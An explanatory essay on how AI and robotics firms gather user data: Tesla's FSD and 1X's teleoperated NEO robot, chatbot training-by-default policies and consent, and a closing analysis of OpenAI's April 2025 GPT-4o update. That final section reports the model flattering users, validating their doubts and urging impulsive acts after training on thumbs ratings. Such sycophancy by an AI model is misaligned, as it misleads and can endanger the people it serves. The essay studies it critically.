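In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of real driving data to make unsupervised driving safe. According to Electrek, he had earlier put the figure at 6 billion. If he is right, Tesla could not finish the system without first having customers use an incomplete version.

But those customers also pay for FSD. Tesla's finance chief has promoted it to investors at $99 a month and predicted that its safety would increase sales. In the formula from the first section, *R* alone may justify the release, even if *v* is zero. Other carmakers sell driver assistance without planning to run robotaxis, so Tesla would very likely sell some version of FSD even if it could not train on any more clips. The data motive might explain why Tesla lets people use it on so many kinds of street, including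 some that it handles badly, but customers are also paying to use it on all those streets.

Tesla also collected training data in other ways. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, maps a city in detail before launching there. Musk has dismissed this as too slow and costly, but former employees told Reuters that Tesla did something similar in Austin, filming the area for months and training the software on particular streets.

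### Home robots with a person at the controls

Makers of household robots lack data like that from Tesla's fleet, because hardly anyone has recorded housework from a robot's point of view. 1X plans to collect such recordings with NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot that it began selling before NEO could do most chores alone. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

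When 1X's home robot NEO can't manage a task, a 1X employee sees through its cameras and moves its body remotely. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that these operators would do most tasks at launch, a trade-off that 1X says will speed up training towards autonomy. Each session can pair camera footage with the movements the operator chose, giving the robot an example to imitate. The Chinese technology writer 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, describes the strategy as getting into homes early, with people as backup, to collect data and make the robot smarter later.

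The price fits this account. Suppose an operator costs 1X $25 an hour. The robot's monthly rent would then pay for about 20 hours of help and leave nothing to cover the robot itself. 1X must expect either that owners will need much less help or that the recordings and future sales will make up for the loss.

Early buyers must agree to let operators see through the robot's cameras, according to Particle.news, and 1X calls the exchange of data for progress a "social contract". But according to another Particle.news summary, owners can decide when an operator may connect and which parts of the home are off limits, and 1X can blur people in the operator's view.

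Only the owner has these controls. A guest, a child or a plumber hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that a person is operating the robot. Blurring hides a guest's face and body but not a letter on the table, and the summary lists no similar protection for what guests say. The owner is responsible for warning them, but might find it easier to send the robot to another room.

NEO could do very little on its own when orders opened. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried it found it slow and error-prone, and saw it do nothing autonomously. 1X has since announced a new AI model that it says is starting to let NEO learn by itself. In July 2026 the company showed new hands screwing in light bulbs and picking grapes, but engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements or were controlling them remotely. Vargas (2026) concluded in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable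 autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In late October the Russian magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

Deliveries were also slow to start. 1X had its California factory in full production by May, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company said in a press release carried by ohsem.me that it was sending the first robots to its laboratory and to internal home testing, a sensible way to find the worst faults before customers receive them. As of August, it planned to deliver to the first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*.

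### What would make an early release defensible

An early release is easiest to defend when the product can do little harm while the company learns. OpenAI could cut off access to its long-running model. NEO is soft and slow, though 1X also advertises that it can lift 154 pounds. FSD can kill people, so its safety depends on keeping drivers attentive and keeping the software out of conditions it can't handle. The visibility investigation exposes a flaw in the second safeguard, because software that doesn't detect that its cameras are blinded can't hand over control in time. Musk has also talked of relaxing the requirement for driver attention. He told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would soon allow people to "text and drive, essentially", though it had not done so six months later.

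Users should also know what they are taking part in. ChatGPT's notice explained this in a few lines on the screen. Tesla tells drivers in the fine print that FSD does not make the car autonomous, but the product's name and the company's safety claims encourage them to believe it does. People thinking of buying a robot may be no better informed. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers and found that three were labelled as showing autonomous behaviour, while five gave no indication. 1X's launch post for NEO on the social network X, which had 69 million impressions, had no such label in its text.

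A better notice would not have helped the motorcyclist in Maryland, because bystanders can't consent. They depend on someone else to decide what risk is acceptable, and in the United States that decision often comes after release. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the vehicle as safe (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). European regulators did require evidence before customers could use FSD, but the engineers' test drives were too short to prove much.

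Regulators also need better information about products already on the road. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies disclose the miles their vehicles drive, the types of road and the methods behind their safety claims, and to report incidents such as dangerous encounters with pedestrians and school buses. They complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds crash details as confidential. In the four July reports of fatal crashes, Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was supposed to operate on that road. Other carmakers and the families of the dead therefore can't learn much from those crashes, even if Tesla does.

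Finally, the people who bore the risk should benefit from what the company learns, and here Tesla's record is poor. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened in November 2023. On 28 June 2024, seven months later and one day after submitting its report of the crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects impaired cameras. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which would make it harder to learn from them.

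Some Tesla owners may never get the finished product. In October 2026, Tesla said unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars the following year, but it skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading cars that have an older computer, HW3 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If those cars can't run the new software and Tesla doesn't upgrade them, their owners will have helped train a system that only people with newer cars can use.

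## Free chatbots and training on conversations by default

OpenAI and Anthropic train by default on the chats of individual users, and they exempt businesses. Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing, but the same default applies to those who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude for a better service, so free use alone doesn't explain it. Tesla's customers likewise pay for the driving software they help to train.

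### What six companies' policies allow

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates had nearly 90% of the American market. The Stanford University researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the notices that users see. They labelled passages in the resulting 28 documents by hand. Most of their categories came from California's privacy law, but they added new ones for AI training. A second team member checked each person's labels.

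The researchers found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. The finding rests on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which says Amazon may keep users' content to improve its services, "including AI models". Anthropic still asked for permission first when the researchers collected the policies, but it switched to training by default that autumn. The study can't show how many chats any company actually trains on, because a policy describes only what the company allows itself to do.

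The companies differed more in what they did with the chats. Google deleted them after 18 months by default but kept chats for three years if human reviewers had read them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft's policies described removing names, phone numbers and similar details before training, and Microsoft also excluded the contents of uploaded files. Meta also allowed itself to train on posts and photos from its social networks, but not on private messages. OpenAI and Microsoft explained how to opt out, while Meta's and Amazon's documents described no clear way to do so.

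Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, though it didn't check ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but didn't train on their chats, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues think that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats by default, because they allow users from the age of 13 and their policies mention no exception for teenagers. This inference is reasonable, but an explicit statement in the policies would be stronger evidence.

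### Free, paid and business versions in 2026

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the consumer terms of five services as of 23 February 2026. The table below combines that comparison with the companies' pages for ChatGPT and Claude, including OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, which gives the default for each plan.

| Service | Free version | Paid personal version | Business version | What users lose by opting out |
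|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trains by default | Trains by default | Doesn't train by default | Nothing stated |
| Claude | Trains by default | Trains by default | Exempt from the consumer training terms | Nothing stated |
| Gemini | Trains while "Keep Activity" is on | Trains while "Keep Activity" is on | Not compared | Saved chat history |
| Grok | Trains by default | Trains by default | Not compared | Nothing stated |
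| DeepSeek | May train; default unclear | Not clearly documented | Not compared | Unclear |

Google's design puts the most pressure on users because one setting, "Keep Activity", controls both whether Gemini saves a conversation and whether Google may train on it. Someone who wants to return to last week's chat about a work project therefore has to let Google train on it. Christakis recommends separating the two choices, as OpenAI does.

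Opting out is also less complete than it looks. It generally covers only new conversations, and a company can't remove what a finished model has already learned. Like OpenAI, Grok's maker, xAI, may still train on conversations that a user rates, even after the user opts out. In January 2026 the social network X, where many people use Grok, changed its terms to claim a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this may weaken the separate opt-out. ChatGPT's temporary chats are exempt from training, but if a user saves one, OpenAI treats it as a regular chat and applies the account's usual training setting.

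Companies exempt organisations from training by default, but not individuals who pay. If users gave permission to train in exchange for a free service, companies would have reason to exempt paying individuals too. In the formula from the first section, a record from a subscriber and one from a law firm may have the same training value, *v*. But a law firm has secrets to protect and staff who read contracts, so it might cancel if the company trained on its documents, which would lower *R*. An individual is unlikely to cancel, or even to look for the setting. The companies can therefore train on individuals' chats without losing much revenue, whether or not those individuals pay.

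### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on a consumer's chats only if the person had opted in or submitted feedback, and some people chose Claude for that reason. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, which also apply when people use Claude Code, its programming agent, through those plans. Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API for developers kept their old terms.

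Existing users saw a window asking them to accept the new terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a prominent black "Accept" button and a much smaller switch for training, which was already on. New users got the choice while signing up. Anthropic moved the deadline for choosing from 28 September to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, people had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

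The switch also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data. If it is on, the company may keep chats for up to five years, compared with 30 days if it is off. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the longer period applies to copies in the company's training systems, which it separates from the user's identity. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training whatever the setting. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep it for two years even if the user has opted out.

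The new terms apply only to new or resumed chats. Users can easily make an older chat available for training by accident, because asking one more question in it counts as resuming it. Even under the new terms, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes incognito chats and the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, but not text that a user copies from those services into a chat.

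Anthropic said it made the change mainly because the data would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make the systems that detect harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, the company also said that real interactions show which answers people find most helpful and accurate. heise online attributed the decision to intense competition in the AI market.

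The safety reason has some merit. Anthropic may use flagged chats for safety work even when people opt out, and it can learn about false alarms from those. But to find the dangerous conversations its detectors miss, it needs a broader sample that includes unflagged chats. That sample wouldn't have to include every chat from consumers who don't opt out, and detecting scams doesn't require training Claude to write better code. The coding sessions are valuable for the same reason that Cursor's were.

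Anthropic offered both free and paid versions of Claude to consumers before it began training on their chats by default. This comes unusually close to a test of whether the product would exist without the training data. The desire for data therefore can't explain why consumer Claude exists, but it is by far the best explanation for the new default and the longer retention.

### Did Claude's users consent?

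Critics tend to underrate the case for calling this consent. Anthropic announced the change, asked every active user to choose, and gave them about six weeks to decide. Christakis describes its opt-out path as one of the more visible among the five services. People who refused kept the same product. Users could change their choice later, and could exclude single conversations by deleting them or using incognito mode. Someone who read the window and left the switch on has consented in any ordinary sense.

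The objection concerns everyone who didn't read the new terms. People often accept such terms to get back to what they were doing, and most never change a default. King and colleagues therefore argue that training by default conflicts with the principle of consent, and they want the law to require companies to ask first. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compares the old and new policies and also describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent.

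Evidence also suggests that many users would object to training on their conversations if they understood it. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, in which fewer than 29% accepted chatbot companies' use of health information for training. In a British study, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of using chatbots.

The position of the switch seems decisive. Anthropic's window already interrupted everyone and required a selection, so showing two equal buttons, or a switch with no position chosen, would have taken no more of the user's time. Apple came close to this in September 2026, when its request to Siri users offered two options. The only practical effect of presetting the switch to "on" was to add the chats of people who didn't notice it or didn't care. Anthropic gave its users fair notice and an easy way to refuse,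 but that isn't the same as getting their consent.

The wording of a switch can influence people too. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues call an attempt to make users feel guilty about opting out. That seems a little harsh, since shared chats can improve the model for other people. But the label mentions only that benefit, and users must look elsewhere to learn that a stranger may read their conversations to improve the model.

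### The people who read the chats

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages and some of the conversations. A reviewer picks a task, reads what the user wrote, summarises what the person seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible answers. Under the guides, reviewers should favour answers that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". The guides are also meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

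Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives and what they have used the chatbot for. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. One person who works with the conversations told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them.

OpenAI replied that it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and indirect references. Such misses are hard to avoid, because a description of a custody dispute, an illness and a job at the only school in a village might identify someone without naming them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

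All of this is consistent with OpenAI's published terms. The company lists improving its models, unless the user has opted out, as one reason staff and contractors may read chats, and it asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". ChatGPT displayed a similar warning when it launched in 2022. Christakis considers Gemini's warning the clearest, but argues that warnings can't solve the problem as long as the product encourages people to confide in it. If a chatbot asks sympathetic follow-up questions about a medical symptom, people will share details even if a help page advises against it.

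Human review probably does benefit users, because a trained reviewer can add information that the user's reaction doesn't contain. For example, a reviewer can mark down a flattering answer that the user liked. But most of the loss of privacy falls on the people who supply the most revealing conversations, while everyone benefits from the improvement.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. The company wouldn't train on these chats or use them for adverts, and people would read them only in exceptional cases. It could still remember a user's medicines and allergies, but only within that mode. The company would lose some of its most informative records, so if it wants training data, it has a reason not to build such a mode, or to make it hard to find.

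A trained model could also reveal private details, because models sometimes memorise their training text. Christakis describes an experiment in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book. But they started from the book's own words, and someone trying to extract a stranger's chat would rarely know how it began. Google tested the same family of models and found no personal information in the output it classed as memorised. The risk to any one user seems small, and people reading the chats are a more immediate concern.

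### Adverts as another reason for a free tier

A free chatbot can also earn money from adverts. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might then see adverts for boots. Meta's terms already allowed it to train on those conversations, so it can now use the same chat for both training and advertising.

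OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with American adults on the free version and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Christakis reports that the adverts were labelled and appeared below answers, and that OpenAI excluded sensitive topics. Advertisers received only overall results, not conversations. By default, OpenAI could use a person's past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories to choose adverts. Users who wanted adverts based only on the current conversation had to change a setting, as they did to keep their chats out of training.

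OpenAI's finances help explain why Altman changed course. According to figures Christakis cites, about one in 20 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had a subscription, and OpenAI lost nearly $8 billion in 2025. That loss comes to about $10.50 a year, or 88 cents a month, for each of the 760 million free users. Early advertisers paid $60 per thousand advert views, or 6 cents each. At that rate, showing each free user about 15 adverts a month would cover the loss.

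In practice, adverts would earn less, because $60 was an introductory price for large American brands and most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States. The loss also includes spending unrelated to free users. But the calculation gives a figure to compare with the value of training data. If a free user produces 100 usable conversations a month, each would have to be worth nearly a cent as training material to contribute as much as those 15 adverts. The companies don't publish what a conversation is worth to them. Meta has since put an explicit price on permission to train on users' prompts by offering a discount in return for it.

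OpenAI would almost certainly keep a free version of ChatGPT even if it lost the right to train on users' conversations. The free version brings in subscribers and now advertising income, and closing it would send hundreds of millions of users to Google. This was less obvious before adverts arrived in February 2026, after more than three years without them. Even then, the hope of later income from such a large audience would probably have been enough reason to keep the free version.

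Adverts don't explain the training default, though. Anthropic trains on conversations by default but shows no adverts in Claude. In February 2026 it spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign mocking adverts in chatbots, and its July 2026 privacy policy update said that Claude "remains ad-free". OpenAI shows no adverts on its more expensive personal plans but still trains on them by default. Advertising and the need for training data do both favour longer and more frequent conversations, which supply more records and more places for adverts. Christakis also warns that advertising gives companies another reason to keep chats for longer.

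### What the free subscriptions in India show

In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, which it had launched there three months earlier at 399 rupees a month. Google had just announced 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan for customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had already arranged a free year for customers of Jio's rival Airtel. The companies normally sold these plans, which raises the question of whether they gave them away to get data.

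Indians could already use ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI could already train on those chats by default. The free year would therefore have added only the data from new users and from the extra use that higher limits allowed, such as longer conversations and more uploaded images.

Some of those records may have been particularly valuable. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model implies that the data motive is strongest for the kinds of data a company lacks, and everyday conversations in Tamil or in a mixture of Hindi and English are much scarcer than English ones. In a policy that King and colleagues quote, Microsoft similarly justifies training on consumers' chats by saying that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references.

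The time limit suggests that the companies mainly wanted paying subscribers rather than training data. A company that mainly wanted conversations would have reason to keep access free for as long as they were useful, whereas a free year followed by a bill is the usual way to get regular users to subscribe. The timing of the offers also suggests that the companies were trying to win a very large market before their rivals did. Without the right to train on Indian users' chats, they would very likely have made the same offers, perhaps for a shorter period, though the data may have made the offers easier to justify.

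### Does competition protect users?

These companies compete intensely, and a user who dislikes one chatbot's terms can switch to another in seconds. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can protect users well under certain conditions, even if no company cares about their interests.

The model has one user, Alice, and several AI providers. Alice has to choose an action, and the providers know things that would help her choose well. Each provider cares about what she does, but for its own reasons. Each commits in advance to a way of conversing, much as a company fixes an AI model before releasing it. In the simplest version, Alice then compares the AI models and uses the one that helps her most.

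The theorem needs the user's interests to lie roughly within the mix of the providers' aims. More precisely, there must be weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the world

| *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u* | ≤ *ε*

Here *u* is what an outcome is worth to Alice, *U*₁ is what it is worth to the first provider, and *ε* is the largest error in the match. If the condition holds, then in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing its model alone,

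Alice's benefit ≥ her benefit from a perfectly aligned model − 2*ε*

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each model aims for good treatment for the patient but also favours its maker's drug. If every relevant company has a model on the market, these biases cancel out when the doctor averages the companies' aims, leaving the patient's interest.

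The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Alice ended up with much less than a perfectly aligned model would give her. Any provider could then win her over by offering that model. If none does, each must like the current outcome at least as well as the one with the perfect model, so the current outcome must also score at least as high on the weighted mix of their aims. But that mix nearly matches Alice's own interests, so the perfect model, which is much better for her, would score higher. This is a contradiction, so at least one provider has a reason to switch.

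The argument fails if all the providers want the same thing from Alice and she doesn't want it herself. Suppose that telling the chatbot her medical history would improve its answers to half of her questions. The chatbot can identify which questions those are, but Alice can't. Keeping her history private is always worth 6 points to her. Sharing it is worth 9 when it improves the answer and 5 when it doesn't, because she loses privacy. Every provider gets the same number of points as Alice, plus 3 whenever she shares, because it wants the data.

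| What the chatbots advise | Average benefit to Alice | Average value to each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Share only when it helps | 7.5 | 9 |
| Always share | 7 | 10 |

If all the chatbots always advise sharing, Alice does best by following the advice, since 7 points is more than 6. A provider that switched to honest advice would win her over but would drop from 10 points to 9, so none of them switches. Adding more providers with the same motive doesn't change this, because every provider's aim includes the extra 3 points and no weighting of those aims can cancel them. Honest advice from every provider would also be stable, so competition might still produce a good result, but it no longer guarantees one.

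A single provider with no use for the data would restore the guarantee. In the example, it would value honest advice at 7.5 and the alternative at 7, so it would switch to honest advice and Alice would choose it. Such providers exist. King and colleagues mention Proton, which keeps no logs of conversations, and models that people can run on their own computers. But these protect users only if the users can tell the advice is better and are willing to accept any loss of quality or convenience. The mathematical model assumes that Alice understands every available chatbot and acts on that knowledge perfectly, an assumption that the surveys of real users contradict.

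The experiments in the paper don't test a shared motive. In one, Collina and colleagues asked a language model to rate films using 100 differently worded instructions. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted mix of the results had about 70% to 75% less error than any single version. Different wordings produce different errors, so some cancel out. A wish for users' conversations, however, comes from the business itself, and five of the six companies in the Stanford study already trained on them by default before Anthropic did.

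The theorem also leaves out an incentive that could help users. Its providers care only about what Alice does, and gain nothing from being her choice. Real companies do want to be chosen, for both the revenue and the data, so one of them might give up some data to attract more people. Anthropic did this until 2025 and then stopped, which suggests that giving up data wasn't winning enough users to make up for the loss. It still competes by not showing adverts, a difference everybody can see. Users don't see training, so a company gets less credit for giving up their data.

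### What the law requires

No US federal law requires chatbot companies to ask users before training on their chats. California's privacy law requires companies to tell people what they collect and why, and gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive information. It doesn't prohibit the collection, but it does say that companies should collect no more than they need for a stated purpose. King and colleagues doubt that regulators can easily enforce this limit when the purpose is a general AI system that benefits from almost any data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in three cases it has made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it.

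The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one basis, but a setting that is on by default probably wouldn't count as consent, since the EU's highest court has required active consent for advertising cookies. The companies in the Stanford study that mentioned the GDPR relied on "legitimate interest" instead. This basis doesn't require consent, but users can object, and their rights must not outweigh the company's interest. An opt-out can therefore be lawful in Europe even if it doesn't amount to consent. The rules are stricter for information about matters such as health or religion, which people often mention to chatbots, and European regulators have said that a company can't shift its responsibility to users by telling them what not to type.

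Changing the terms is harder to justify for data a company already holds than for new data. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, and unless they consent, the new purpose generally has to be compatible with the original one. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. Anthropic announced its change and excluded old conversations that users didn't resume, which avoids the most obvious version of this problem. Resumed chats are more doubtful, because a user who adds one line to an old conversation may be letting Anthropic train on months of messages written when the company had promised not to.

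## The GPT-4o update that trained on users' reactions

When ChatGPT users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they give OpenAI a label as well as a conversation. In April 2025 the company used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company soon published a fairly detailed account of the mistake, and reporters later learned more from its employees.

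### HH, the version that users preferred

OpenAI's engineers made many slightly different versions of GPT-4o, then picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They gave these to small groups of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

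The return rate mattered a great deal by then. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had brought in an audience measurement company to track how often people used it. He recalled that this was controversial because colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive its demonstrations were and didn't see why usage mattered.

HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

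OpenAI's own account is milder. The company says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. The employees' account is worse for the company because it means OpenAI had correctly identified the problem before the release.

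OpenAI went with the A/B test result and began the release on 24 April. It completed the release the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later listed more serious faults, including fuelling people's anger, validating their doubts and urging them to act on impulse.

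By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o and returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it.

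### How ratings weakened the main reward

HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Employees who investigated the failure gave the Times a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

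Ratings are useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If a chatbot writes a program that crashes, its user has a good reason to be unhappy. But ratings are less reliable when the pleasing answer differs from the accurate one, because people usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

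Suppose someone asks whether a job application is ready to send. It has a weak second paragraph. An accurate answer points this out, while a flattering one calls the application superb. Training gives each answer a total score of

(1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × rating reward

where *w* is the weight on ratings. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or said that it combines rewards in this way, so the numbers below are invented. The accurate answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from ratings. The flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9. It does fairly well on the main reward because it is polite, relevant and safe, and wrong about only one thing.

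| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The flattering answer overtakes once *w* passes 0.2, when the main reward still has four times the weight of the ratings. If the accurate answer leads by *a* on the main reward and the flattering one leads by *b* on ratings, the tipping point is

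*w* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4. A company can therefore prevent the switch by giving ratings less weight or by making its main reward better at recognising flattery. If the main reward had given the flattering answer a score of only 0.4, the tipping point would have been 0.5.

The example also shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm when combined. Suppose two changes each raise the weight on ratings by 0.12, starting from zero. When each is tested separately, the accurate answer still scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72. Together they raise the weight to 0.24, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.73.

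That lead is tiny, but reinforcement learning acts on it repeatedly. If each round of training multiplied the odds of the higher-scoring, flattering answer by 1.1, a model that flattered people 10% of the time at first would do so more than 90% of the time after 50 rounds.

### Why OpenAI's tests approved it

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Training had already pushed HH towards answers that earned good ratings, so HH was likely to do well on the test. If users rate flattering answers more highly, a test based on ratings will be biased towards flattery too, and including more users won't remove that bias.

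None of OpenAI's other checks measured sycophancy before a release. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

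The complaints after the release don't prove that most people disliked HH. The Times describes the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and HH might have gone on winning A/B tests for months. When Facebook gave extra weight to emoji reactions, its own data showed more misinformation, whereas most of the warning about HH came from people who had talked to it and disliked its responses.

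### Choices between two answers

OpenAI had only recently added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training, but it was already using another kind of user reaction. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025), it did this millions of times a day, and the choices helped to train the model. People involved in the training said OpenAI called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

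A company would want these choices because ChatGPT's users compare a million pairs of answers in less than a day, for free. An expert who compared 100 pairs a day would need 10,000 days to do the same.

OpenAI hasn't published how LUPO worked. The standard way of learning from such choices gives each answer a score *r*, and fits the scores so that

probability that a user picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

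If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is about 0.4 higher. The model then learns to write answers with high scores. The score depends on how many people preferred an answer, but not on how much it mattered to them. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer a flattering answer and gain one point each from it, while the other 40 are misled by it and lose five points each. The flattering answer wins the vote by 60 to 40, but the group loses 140 points overall.

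One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that the update raised ChatGPT's daily use by "a 'wow' bump," not just a small, statistically significant one. But other people who worked on the model said that versions trained heavily on users' reactions improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. When OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, it did far better than expected.

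A science test doesn't measure everything people want from a chatbot, so this doesn't prove that users were rewarding charm over substance. A model that has learned a natural tone may write a much better email for someone, even if it knows no more chemistry than before. Still, the results suggest that the model improved mostly in manner. Some of that would be real user benefit and some would be flattery, and a count of daily users can't separate the two.

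People who worked on the model said some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make it unsafe. The engineers kept using the signals in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful. Once a model had learned to copy users' preferences, a person who worked on GPT-4o explained, engineers could feed those preferences into their algorithm and "max out the score".

The details about LUPO, the rise in daily use and the warnings all come from unnamed sources. OpenAI itself has confirmed that it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in April and that they probably made the model more agreeable. If the Journal's sources are right, that update strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had, which would help explain why GG was also too flattering.

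### What can be blamed on the training

In March 2025, weeks before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A support group told the Journal that it had collected 250 cases, the vast majority involving ChatGPT. Several families are suing OpenAI.

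HH can't have caused most of this, because it was available for less than a week. The versions of GPT-4o that were available for longer are more plausible causes. A chatbot that agrees with everything is obviously dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI and some others reply that nobody yet knows how much chatbots contribute, or whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

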